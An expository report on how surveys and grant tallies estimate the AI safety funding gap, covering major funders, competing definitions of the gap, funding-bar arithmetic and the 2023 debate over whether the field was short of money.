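# Surveys and landscape reports that estimate the AI safety funding gap

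## What a funding gap is, and who funds AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, especially future systems that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. It includes technical research (such as how to make a system do what its users intend and how to test it for dangerous abilities), work on laws and company policies, and training for people entering the field. Some people in the field work for AI companies. Many of the others work in nonprofits, in universities or on their own, and depend on grants.

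Since about 2017, people in AI safety have tried to estimate how much worthwhile safety work isn't done for lack of money, which is usually called the funding gap. Some have added up grants or collected remarks by grantmakers, while others have asked organisations what they need or polled researchers. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the field's finances have changed so much and partly because "funding gap" has at least four meanings that people seldom distinguish.

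According to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, donors gave about $9 million for AI safety work in 2017, and a single funder gave over $400 million in 2025. The guide's best guess is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

### Who pays for the work

That single funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also gives to global health and farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people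 into the field and setting up places for them to work). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The $351 million for 2025 is lower than 80,000 Hours' figure for that year, probably because the two organizations count different work as AI safety. Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

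The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has made grants since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), SFF allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed that year.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes much smaller grants, mainly to individuals and early-stage projects, and covers other catastrophic risks besides AI. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023), written for prospective donors, reports that the fund approved 263 of 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, with an average grant of $34,600. Historically, about 40% of its money had come from Open Philanthropy. This is regranting, in which one funder gives money to another that chooses the recipients, and adding up both funders'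 grants counts that money twice.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. It had moved more than $55 million between its founding in 2018 and late 2023, according to Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Many of AI safety's early donors came out of it.)

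Companies pay for safety work mainly by employing their own safety teams. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese (2023) guessed that the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture represented about $32 million a year in support (range $19 million to $54 million). Those companies have grown enormously since, so the figure is only of historical interest. Companies also fund outside work, but less than the big philanthropists do. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Tallinn, contributed to a fund of just over $10 million. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

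Governments began funding AI safety later. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and the US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the NSF money, as McAleese notes, so the government figure in a tally can include philanthropic funding.

The FTX Future Fund, once a large funder of AI safety, opened in February 2022 with money from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and shut down that November when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, but warns that this may be too high if many of the grants never reached their recipients. Skoglund and Jona estimate that the collapse also removed several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding, spread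 over all the causes the fund supported. This loss contributed to the shortage that people in AI safety began to report in 2023.

By late 2026 donors were expecting much more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since gone public. It had pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

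These sums are for all causes, and nobody knows what share AI safety will get. They also rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so a crash could shrink the wealth of old and new donors at the same time.

### Four meanings of the term

Skoglund and Jona saw signs of more funding gaps in AI safety in 2023, and explained the term, which they call "nebulous", in a footnote. They understand GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, to mean everything it could fund beyond a set benchmark of cost-effectiveness. For a nonprofit, a funding gap is typically the amount it needs to keep operating. Skoglund and Jona had no precise definition in mind, and meant only that more projects above various grantmakers' bars might be going unfunded.

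Writers on AI safety use the term in both of the ways the footnote contrasts, and in two others:

- A budget shortfall is the difference between what an organisation plans to spend and what it has raised.
- An above-bar gap is the cost of unfunded work that meets a stated standard of value per dollar.
- A needs-based gap is the difference between what someone judges the problem to require and what the world now spends on it.
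- A neglect claim holds that one kind of work gets too small a share of the money. It may or may not come with a dollar figure.

A budget shortfall is the easiest kind of funding gap to measure, since it takes only a budget and a bank statement, but it depends on how ambitious the plan is. An organisation that has raised $3 million and plans to spend $4 million is $1 million short. If it raises its planned spending to $6 million, its shortfall triples, but a donor can't judge from the larger figure whether the extra work is any good.

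Needs-based gaps address the question most people care about, which is whether the world is doing enough, but someone has to decide what "enough" is. Muehlhauser (2026) writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that society has built very little of the infrastructure it needs to cope with advanced AI. This statement doesn't put a dollar figure on that need, and doing so requires assumptions about how hard the problem is and how much of it money can solve.

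The best case for claims of neglect comes from Savoie (2022), *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps*, which argues that a sentence like "EA has a funding gap" is too coarse to be useful. A large funder with limited time for evaluation will prefer organisations that can absorb a lot of money, because ten charities that can each use $1 million take ten times as long to evaluate as one that can use $10 million. Small, strong projects can therefore go unfunded in a field that everybody considers well funded. Savoie also considers how many independent funders a field has, since one funder with $10 million would almost certainly choose differently from ten funders with $1 million each. This matters for AI safety, where a single funder supplied well over half the philanthropic money through 2024, by an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. A group that this funder does not favour has few other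 potential funders, however large the field's total funding.

### The funding bar, and a gap that depends on it

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a grantmaker will fund a project. GiveWell's bar is unusually explicit because it is a multiple of a benchmark, the good done by giving a dollar in cash to someone living in poverty in a low-income country. GiveWell estimates this multiple for each programme. As of May 2026, the bar was six times the benchmark, according to GiveWell (2026).

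Given a bar, the above-bar gap follows from simple arithmetic. Let *C*(*b*) be the total cost of all projects whose value per dollar is at or above the bar *b*, and let *M* be the money available to them. Then

*Gap*(*b*) = max(0, *C*(*b*) − *M*).

The "max" keeps the gap from falling below zero when there is money to spare.

Suppose there are five projects and $3 million to spend on them.

| Project | Cost | Value per dollar | Cost of this project and all better ones | Gap if the bar is set here |
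| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1m | 10 | $1m | $0 |
| B | $2m | 8 | $3m | $0 |
| C | $2m | 6 | $5m | $2m |
| D | $3m | 4 | $8m | $5m |
| E | $4m | 2 | $12m | $9m |

At a bar of 8, only A and B qualify. Together they cost $3 million, and the gap is $0. At a bar of 4, C and D also qualify, which raises the total to $8 million and the gap to $5 million. With no bar, every project qualifies and the gap is $9 million. People using different bars could therefore honestly report different gaps for the same projects and the same bank balance.

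The dollars in a gap are not equally valuable either. A $9 million gap is 80% bigger than a $5 million gap, but the value of the unfunded work is only a third higher, because the extra $4 million is all for project E, the weakest of the five.

The no-bar calculation adds up everything applicants ask for. Lightspeed Grants, a fund that Tallinn mainly financed, had $5 million to give in 2023 and received requests for about $150 million. Skoglund and Jona decline to call this a gap because they could not know whether any rejected applications had cleared the bar.

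The LTFF has published something close to the full calculation. Its fund managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average is above a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and then 2.9. Zhang and Parikh describe ranking six months of applications by score and adding up the costs from the top down. It would take roughly $5 million to fund everything above 2.5, and $7.5 million to fund everything above 2.0. The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, so its gap for the half-year was around $4 million at the 2.5 threshold and around $6.5 million at the 2.0 threshold.

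These figures are less reliable than they look. The managers score carefully only near the threshold, and a score mostly reflects how likely a grant is to clear it, so the scores are a poor measure of value per dollar. Two senses of "funding gap" also coincide here, because the LTFF was trying to raise the same $5 million, so its above-bar gap at 2.5 was also its budget shortfall.

Bars move with the money available, which makes it hard to compare funding gaps across years. GiveWell tries to set its bar so that it can fully fund everything above it. When it expected more money in 2026, it lowered the bar from eight times the benchmark to six, which may allow about $90 million in additional grants, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Under a rule like this, the gap above the bar should always be near zero, because the funder raises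 the bar when it has less money. The same post describes needs that far exceed what GiveWell expects to raise, but this is consistent with a near-zero gap because those needs don't depend on the bar. Finding out whether a field has become shorter of money therefore requires either holding the bar fixed or tracking how it changes.

The funding bar in AI safety is mostly unwritten. Coefficient Giving publishes a bar for global health and wellbeing, but 80,000 Hours points out that it doesn't apply this bar to AI safety. To meet it, a grant's value divided by its cost should be at least about 2,000, where 1 is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. So when one of them reports that projects above the bar lack money, outsiders usually can't reproduce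 the assessment.

### Why a gap can persist when money is plentiful

The formula assumes that grantmakers fund the best projects first. Suppose the $3 million in the example grows to $12 million, enough for all five projects. The formula now gives a gap of zero at every bar. But if no grantmaker has had time to look at project C, or if C is a plan for an institute that nobody is available to run, $2 million of work above a bar of 6 still goes unfunded, and more money would not help.

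Assessment takes time because someone has to find the project, check what the applicants say about themselves and decide whether the plan makes sense. In a discussion under Muehlhauser's post, a reader named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked how that fitted with a funder that had money to spare. Muehlhauser, who helps run Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking, gave four reasons why a group it rates highly may still be short:

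- The group wants a wider mix of donors, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- Its extra plans would do some good, but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently found a use for more money, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for review.

Plans that fall below the bar leave a budget shortfall but no above-bar gap. A group in search of other donors has a shortfall that Coefficient Giving could fill only by defeating the purpose. The last two reasons describe real above-bar gaps, and staff time is what keeps them open. (The post was a recruitment notice for grantmakers, so it had every reason to dwell on staff time.)

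Funders can also hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. If a donor waits and another funds a project they both like, the first can spend the money on something only they care about. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for philanthropists, tries to remove this incentive by having funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round.

Some work also goes undone because there is nobody to do it. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and its *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Muehlhauser lists some of what is still missing, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Most methods of estimating the funding gap will miss projects like these. Until a founder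 comes forward, there is no application for a grantmaker to score and no organisation to report a shortfall, so the work can appear only in an estimate of what the problem needs.

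## Counting the money already spent

The simplest way to study AI safety funding is to add up what funders have already given. Many large funders publish their grants, which makes the addition easy, but careful people can disagree about what to include and reach totals that differ by a factor of two.

Anyone adding up past spending on AI safety starts with a list of funders. A few foundations with public databases are quick to cover, but a list of only those foundations leaves out companies, governments and most private donors. The next step is to decide which grants count as AI safety. A project on detecting deception in language models obviously counts, but a fellowship for policy staff or a university project on more reliable image recognition might not. Some funders support several causes without labelling their grants, so the person compiling the total has to guess what share went to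 AI safety.

Compilers have to decide which year or years to count a multi-year grant in. In 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. A compiler can count all $11 million in 2021, when the funder committed it, or $2.2 million in each of the five years, which is probably closer to when the researchers spent it. Compilers also have to subtract regranted money, such as the $3.1 million that the LTFF received from Open Philanthropy in 2023, to avoid counting it twice.

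Companies and universities seldom publish what they spend on safety, so surveys usually estimate how many people work on it there and multiply by the cost per person.

### The counts of 2017 and 2023

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) covered organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) from superintelligent machines. It estimated that they spent $1.75 million in 2014, when the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did almost all the work, $3.3 million in 2015, and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety.

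The estimate is meant to count money when it was spent. For grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, it assumes that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because money takes months to get through a university's bureaucracy. For companies, researchers reported how much of their time they spent on safety, and each full-time researcher was counted as $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Under this method, a researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI can cost about ten times as much without doing any more research. Several key researchers had made such moves, so part of the growth in spending in 2016 was just higher pay.

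The post also forecasts $10.5 million for 2017, based on what its author called very rough guesses. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese cites the same post for the 2017 figure of about $9 million, which 80,000 Hours also uses. If that figure comes from this forecast, the usual starting point for describing the field's growth is a guess made in February 2017.

McAleese worked mainly from the grant databases of four funders connected to effective altruism, and counted only work on risks from advanced AI, leaving out fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, the FTX Future Fund $32 million, SFF $7 million and the LTFF $5 million, about $117 million in total. McAleese estimated that half of the LTFF's $10 million went to AI safety, and subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF in the chart of yearly totals.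 McAleese did not split multi-year grants across years, which is why Open Philanthropy's giving seems to vary so much from year to year.

McAleese estimated company spending as what the safety teams at four AI companies would cost if they were nonprofits, multiplying each team's size by a typical salary and then by two to cover benefits, offices and computing. The factor of two is a compromise between two nonprofits whose tax returns showed total expenses of 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. Team sizes were even less certain. McAleese guessed that Anthropic had between 10 and 40 safety researchers at about $600,000 each, so its contribution could be from $6 million to $32 million. The combined estimate of $32 million a year is probably low, since companies like OpenAI spend far more on computing than nonprofits do.

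The university estimate is much less precise, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million. The low end includes only academics linked to effective altruism, while the high end includes much related research by others. McAleese chose $1 million as a conservative best guess, and added $10 million for the National Science Foundation's programme in 2023 without subtracting Open Philanthropy's share. With individual donors, these sources came to about $45 million in 2023, more than two thirds of it from company teams.

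McAleese also asks whether the field was short of money or talent, and thinks the answer depends on how good someone has to be to count as talented. One test is whether the field would gain more from another talented researcher or from the money for that person's salary, say $100,000. If good candidates were plentiful and money was scarce, the money would be worth more, because somebody could quickly hire another researcher with it.

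The main example is SERI MATS, a research training programme that had 460 applicants in summer 2023 and accepted about 60. The programme cost less than $1 million, so McAleese doubts that money was the problem and guesses that mentors and people able to run such a programme were scarce. He concludes that shortages of money, talent and leadership all held the field back to some extent. This is reasonable but rests on little evidence, since nobody knows how many of the about 400 rejected applicants would have done useful research. A commenter on the overview added that if very few people are good enough, the field needs more money to find and train them.

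### Did funding fall by 30% in 2023?

In July 2023 McAleese projected that the major funders connected to effective altruism would give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona doubted this because the projection assumed that Open Philanthropy would spend only $50 million. They counted about $36 million in its public grants from January to July. Extending that rate to December, with some allowance for late reporting, they estimated a total closer to $60 million, even without Open Philanthropy's separate fieldbuilding programme. They added that, according to a job advertisement, its AI programme aimed to give away more than $100 million a year.

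They still thought the major funders would probably give less than in 2022. The disputed $10 million is less than a tenth of the 2022 total, so it would reduce a 30% fall to about 20%.

Later figures are closer to McAleese's projection. The January 2025 version of the overview puts Open Philanthropy's 2023 spending at about $46 million, SFF's at about $30 million and the LTFF's at about $4.3 million. The total is about $80 million, 31% less than the $117 million for 2022. Most of the fall is due to FTX, which accounted for $32 million of the 2022 total. Without FTX, the 2022 total is $85 million and the fall is about 6%.

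The $46 million is also McAleese's own count, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier count. If both are right, Open Philanthropy gave $36 million by the end of July and only $10 million in the following five months. That is possible, but it seems more likely that McAleese counted different grants than Skoglund and Jona did.

The two tables for 2024 in the comments on the overview differ even more. A reader projected one from the post and a few other sources, and McAleese later made the other by counting the year's grants.

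| Source of money | Reader's projection | McAleese's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $80m | $63.6m |
| Jaan Tallinn or SFF | $20m | $13.2m |
| FLI | $30m | $5m |
| Safety teams at AI companies | $30m | – |
| British government taskforce | $20m | – |
| National Science Foundation | $5m | $10m |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | – | $9.9m |
| LTFF | $2m | $4m |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | – | $3m |
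| Others | $2m | $2.5m |
| Total | $189m | $111.2m |

Company teams and the British taskforce account for $50 million of the $78 million difference, and FLI for another $25 million. The reader valued a cryptocurrency donation to FLI at $600 million, but assumed that it might sell for $300 million and that FLI would spend this over ten years, or $30 million a year. McAleese estimated $5 million from the grant programmes FLI announced in 2024.

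Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024, $168 million, is more than McAleese's total for all funders and over two and a half times McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's figure covers more kinds of work and may include grants it never published. Any growth between McAleese's series and Coefficient Giving's recent numbers therefore partly reflects a change in what is counted.

### The 2026 funder bulletin

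The most detailed current list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people propose projects publicly and donors choose which to fund. The 1 November 2026 version of the bulletin covers 13 funders and gives sources for most of its numbers.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | A post by Muehlhauser |
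| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A guess, from $130m or more in grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page that it later took down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give, across all its areas |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | A target in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main round |
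| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | ~$15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | A guess, as it published no totals |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Running totals, extended to December |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | ~$10m | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Ten months of donations, extended to December |
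| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the LTFF) | $1.2m | $4m | The $3.7m that the LTFF had left when it closed |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. I am much less confident in the second total because most of it is plans.

Funders don't always give the money they announce. A reader of Skoglund and Jona's post urged later compilers to include the Navigation Fund, which once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, this seems never to have happened.

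Some of the money in the table isn't for AI safety. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, and SFF's figures include other causes. Coefficient Giving's $409 million consists of $324.3 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

Other money is missing from the table. Coefficient Giving's public database doesn't contain its $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, or a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit. There is no 2025 figure for Astralis, although it raised and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table also leaves out spending on company safety teams and government programmes, and $250 million worth of computing that the chipmaker NVIDIA promised for British research over five years.

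The databases keep changing, so two people who use the same source a month apart can get different totals for a year that ended long ago. In two weeks of September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants. The LTFF's public database is also incomplete, lacking about 123 grants, worth $4.9 million, that appear in the fund's own payout chart.

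Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row but thinks this makes little difference overall, which seems right. Suppose that other rows also count all of Lightcone Commons' and BlueDot's grants for 2026, the $29 million that Moskovitz is giving through SFF, and the roughly $3 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund has given through Manifund. The duplicates would come to about $88 million, or 5% of the total. Double counting is a more serious problem for small grants to individuals, because much of that money passes through regranters.

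The same money can also be counted in two different years. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work and began making grants at scale in 2026. If BlueDot uses part of this money for its own grants, that part will be counted in both Coefficient Giving's 2025 total and BlueDot's 2026 total, and checking each year separately for duplicates won't catch it.

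### Three totals for all years

Manifund also runs a database of individual grants. When it launched in August 2026, it covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November it covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Some of the extra $700 million is presumably new giving, and some is older money that the compilers hadn't found before.

Manifund's *Trace* combines funders' lists of grants with American tax filings and disclosures by recipients. It also contains grants for other causes, such as animal welfare, because they came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. An AI system assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund cautions that they may be wrong. For funders that don't report their giving, the database includes best guesses, marked as estimates. Individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million it lists for the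 Tactical Opportunities Fund. It puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while the bulletin puts it at $40 million.

80,000 Hours used a much shorter calculation to estimate that less than $5 billion had been spent on AI safety as of mid-2026. Coefficient Giving had given over $6 billion to all causes, more than half of it outside AI safety, which leaves at most about $3 billion for AI safety. If that were 60% of all AI safety funding, for example, the total would be $5 billion. This is an upper limit, and the true total could be far lower. The method also assumes that private grants are small, which is difficult to check.

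Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the field, has counted the money to argue that a small circle of donors pays for much of the advocacy for strict AI regulation. Fortune (2025) reported her earlier figure of more than $1 billion, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her October 2026 map totals about $2.88 billion, which includes past grants, capital transfers and projections.

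That mixture makes some sense for a study of influence, since an organisation with a large endowment has power before it spends anything, but it is misleading as a measure of spending. A capital transfer may sit in an account for years, as FLI's cryptocurrency donation could have done, and including both the transfer and the grants later made from it counts the same money twice. Projected money may never arrive. Her total is close to Manifund's $2.8 billion from August, but this isn't good evidence for either figure, because they include different things.

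Incentives may also affect what people count. Without inventing any numbers, a critic who wants to show that the field is powerful can count broadly, and a fundraiser who wants to show that it is neglected can count narrowly.

### Why spending doesn't reveal a gap

Even a perfect tally of past grants would not be enough to calculate the funding gap, because it wouldn't show how much money is needed, whether that means the cost of all the work that meets a given standard or the amount the problem requires. It also wouldn't show how much money was available, since a funder may have more than its staff can give away.

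Growth in spending is just as hard to interpret. Skoglund and Jona cite rough estimates of 20 full-time technical safety researchers at the end of 2016 and 300 in September 2022, a fifteenfold increase. Over about the same period, spending grew almost eighteenfold, from $6.6 million to $117 million, though the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Spending seems to have grown roughly as fast as the number of researchers. But the funding gap could still have widened if there were many more good researchers whom nobody could afford to hire.

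A fall in spending can also mislead, because it may not reflect a shortage of good applications. The LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. The fund's outgoing managers attributed its closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

In the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 count, budgets for AI strategy grew by about 20% in 2016 while total spending doubled. The author worried that this could leave gaps in areas such as guidance for policymakers. The growth rates show that strategy's share of spending was shrinking, but they don't show what the right share would have been, so the author had to judge whether it had become too small.

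A tally of grants needs to be read alongside the worthwhile projects that went unfunded, as one small round illustrates. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, finished distributing $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 winners were among those, 58 endorsed projects received nothing, and funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $1.8 million more. That is a crude estimate of the funding gap for projects above the bar, if the bar is reviewers' endorsement. The gap may already be smaller, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and could have funded some of the 58 in its own first round.

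## Reviews built on what grantmakers say

Grantmakers know what they turned down and why, which a total of past grants doesn't show. Another way to look for a funding gap is therefore to collect their statements about their own finances and judge whether these indicate a shortage. Skoglund and Jona did this in October 2023, when many people in AI safety had begun to say that money was tight.

Their review was a by-product of another strategy project, and they labelled it "hot takes for discussion". They spent more than 40 hours trying to understand where money was going and what the field needed. Most of their evidence came from anecdotes and public posts on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. They took many figures at face value and asked more than five people with inside knowledge for comments.

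Some of those people had a stake in the answer. Caleb Parikh ran EA Funds, which includes the LTFF and was appealing for donations at the time. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors and began work in September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. People who run funds are well placed to catch factual mistakes but are unlikely to dispute the conclusion that funds could use more money.

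Skoglund and Jona stated how certain they were about each part of the review. They had high certainty that five new grantmaking bodies had started in 2023, but only low to medium certainty that AI safety had more funding gaps than before. They had medium to high certainty in the figures on money flows, but low certainty that those figures represented what they cared about. The distinction is useful because a fund can correctly report that it is short of money while the field as a whole has plenty. Unlike probabilities, however, verbal ratings can't be scored for accuracy afterwards.

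### The evidence for a shortage in 2023

Much of the discussion began with a short post by John Wentworth, who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, Wentworth (2023) wrote that for years grantmakers had told him they ran out of promising people and projects before they ran out of money, but that this had reversed in the month or two before he wrote. He wasn't a grantmaker and was relaying casual conversations. He gave two examples. Lightspeed Grants had more promising applications than it could fund, and the LTFF, which was funding his own research, could no longer afford every grant it wanted to make.

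Skoglund and Jona list Wentworth's post, the LTFF's own statements and the large number of applications to Lightspeed as separate signs of a shortage, but these are not fully independent. Wentworth's examples were the LTFF and Lightspeed, so his post adds little to what the funds said directly. The funds also shared staff. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightspeed, was a fund manager at the LTFF.

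The replies to Wentworth add some independent evidence. Someone at FAR AI, a research nonprofit, wrote that it could definitely use more funding, but would still rather hire a person who met its standards than have them earn money elsewhere and donate. Another commenter blamed the shortage on FTX, whose money had drawn many new people and projects into the field before it disappeared. A third had heard that wealthy individuals were approaching AI safety professors, who didn't have a good way to spend the money. If so, some of the shortage came from donors and projects failing to find each other.

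A sceptic on the EA Forum said the LTFF seemed to have $2 million in the bank. A fund manager replied that it had $1.8 million, some of it already promised to applicants. The LTFF was giving out more each month than it received, even though it had raised its bar twice since November 2022, the second time only because it feared running out of cash. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) reports that, by the fund's scores, 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have fallen below a new, higher bar.

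In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh (2023) estimated in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the LTFF would be $4.1 million short over six months. (The EAIF is a sister fund that supports effective altruism projects.) The LTFF would ideally give away $1 million a month, so it needed $6.2 million, including $200,000 for operating costs. They expected about $700,000 in donations, and Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, which would bring the total to $2.1 million.

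This is better evidence than a general complaint about money, because the $1 million a month was based on the fund's November 2022 bar, set before it started turning down good projects to save cash. Using the higher bar of August 2023 would have hidden part of the shortage. The result is also close to the gap of around $4 million that Zhang and Parikh had found by ranking applications, although that calculation subtracted the fund's reserves and this one subtracts expected donations.

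By 13 September the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the fund, or $3.3 million with the match, so the fund could spend $550,000 a month. Zhang wrote that it was "no longer very funding constrained", but could still use another $450,000 a month. Skoglund and Jona quote the $450,000 in their October review but omit Zhang's judgment that the worst was over. By 21 December donors had used up the $3.5 million match, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). Using it up took $1.75 million in donations, so the fund had raised at least $5.25 million of the $6.2 million it wanted.

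At most $1.75 million of the $5.25 million was new money for AI safety and similar causes. In the *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy said that it would probably have spent the matching funds on other grants in its longtermist portfolio, which covers AI safety and other risks to humanity's future.

### What 600 applications can show

According to the review, about 600 applicants asked Lightspeed for a total of $150 million in their default requests, when its budget was $5 million. The most they said they could use was about $350 million.

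Skoglund and Jona take this as a sign that many projects were competing for limited money, but not as proof of a gap. Lightspeed's application process is another reason for caution. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) promised a form that would take only one or two hours and invited requests of up to $5 million, so applicants had little to lose by asking for a lot. Adding up the same 600 applicants' answers to two different questions on the form also gives totals that differ by $200 million.

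One evaluator judged the applications against the same bar they had used in earlier SFF and LTFF rounds. About $15 million to $20 million of the requests met it, and the evaluator guessed that they would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Because more money came in, Lightspeed eventually distributed around $10 million and reversed some of its rejections.

| What one counts | Amount | Left after the $10m that Lightspeed gave |
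| --- | --- | --- |
| The most that applicants said they could use | $350m | $340m |
| Default requests | $150m | $140m |
| Requests at the evaluator's bar, including the guess about what more time would find | $20m–$30m | $10m–$20m |
| Requests the evaluator had found at the bar | $15m–$20m | $5m–$10m |

If the one evaluator's judgment is right, the above-bar gap in this round was therefore roughly $5 million to $20 million. That is a small fraction of what applicants requested but at least half as much as Lightspeed gave out. Some of the rejected projects probably found money elsewhere.

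Adding this to the LTFF's shortfall could count some projects twice, since a project could apply to both funds. It is unclear how many did. The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several funders with one form, received around 500 applications in 2023. Its organisers said in a reply to Wentworth that most applicants had not applied to other effective altruism funders such as the LTFF. If that was also true of Lightspeed's applicants, the two shortfalls overlapped only a little.

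### Why the largest funder had a different problem

Skoglund and Jona cite a September 2023 comment by Ajeya Cotra, then the only grantmaker working primarily on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest funder. She wrote that all of Open Philanthropy's teams working on AI were quite understaffed and couldn't evaluate every plausible grant. She had put off inviting open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. The organization was hiring for 16 roles in its work on global catastrophic risks.

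SFF, by contrast, expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023, up from roughly $18 million the year before. So Skoglund and Jona's evidence doesn't show that AI safety had run out of money. They still concluded that the funding system could use more, even though the main limit on Open Philanthropy's AI giving was staff time.

Both could be true because the funders had separate budgets and served different applicants. A commenter under Wentworth's post calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135 averaging $38,000. As Savoie argued, funders short of staff tend to favour large grants. An unknown researcher would therefore more often apply to a fund like the LTFF, which was short of cash in 2023.

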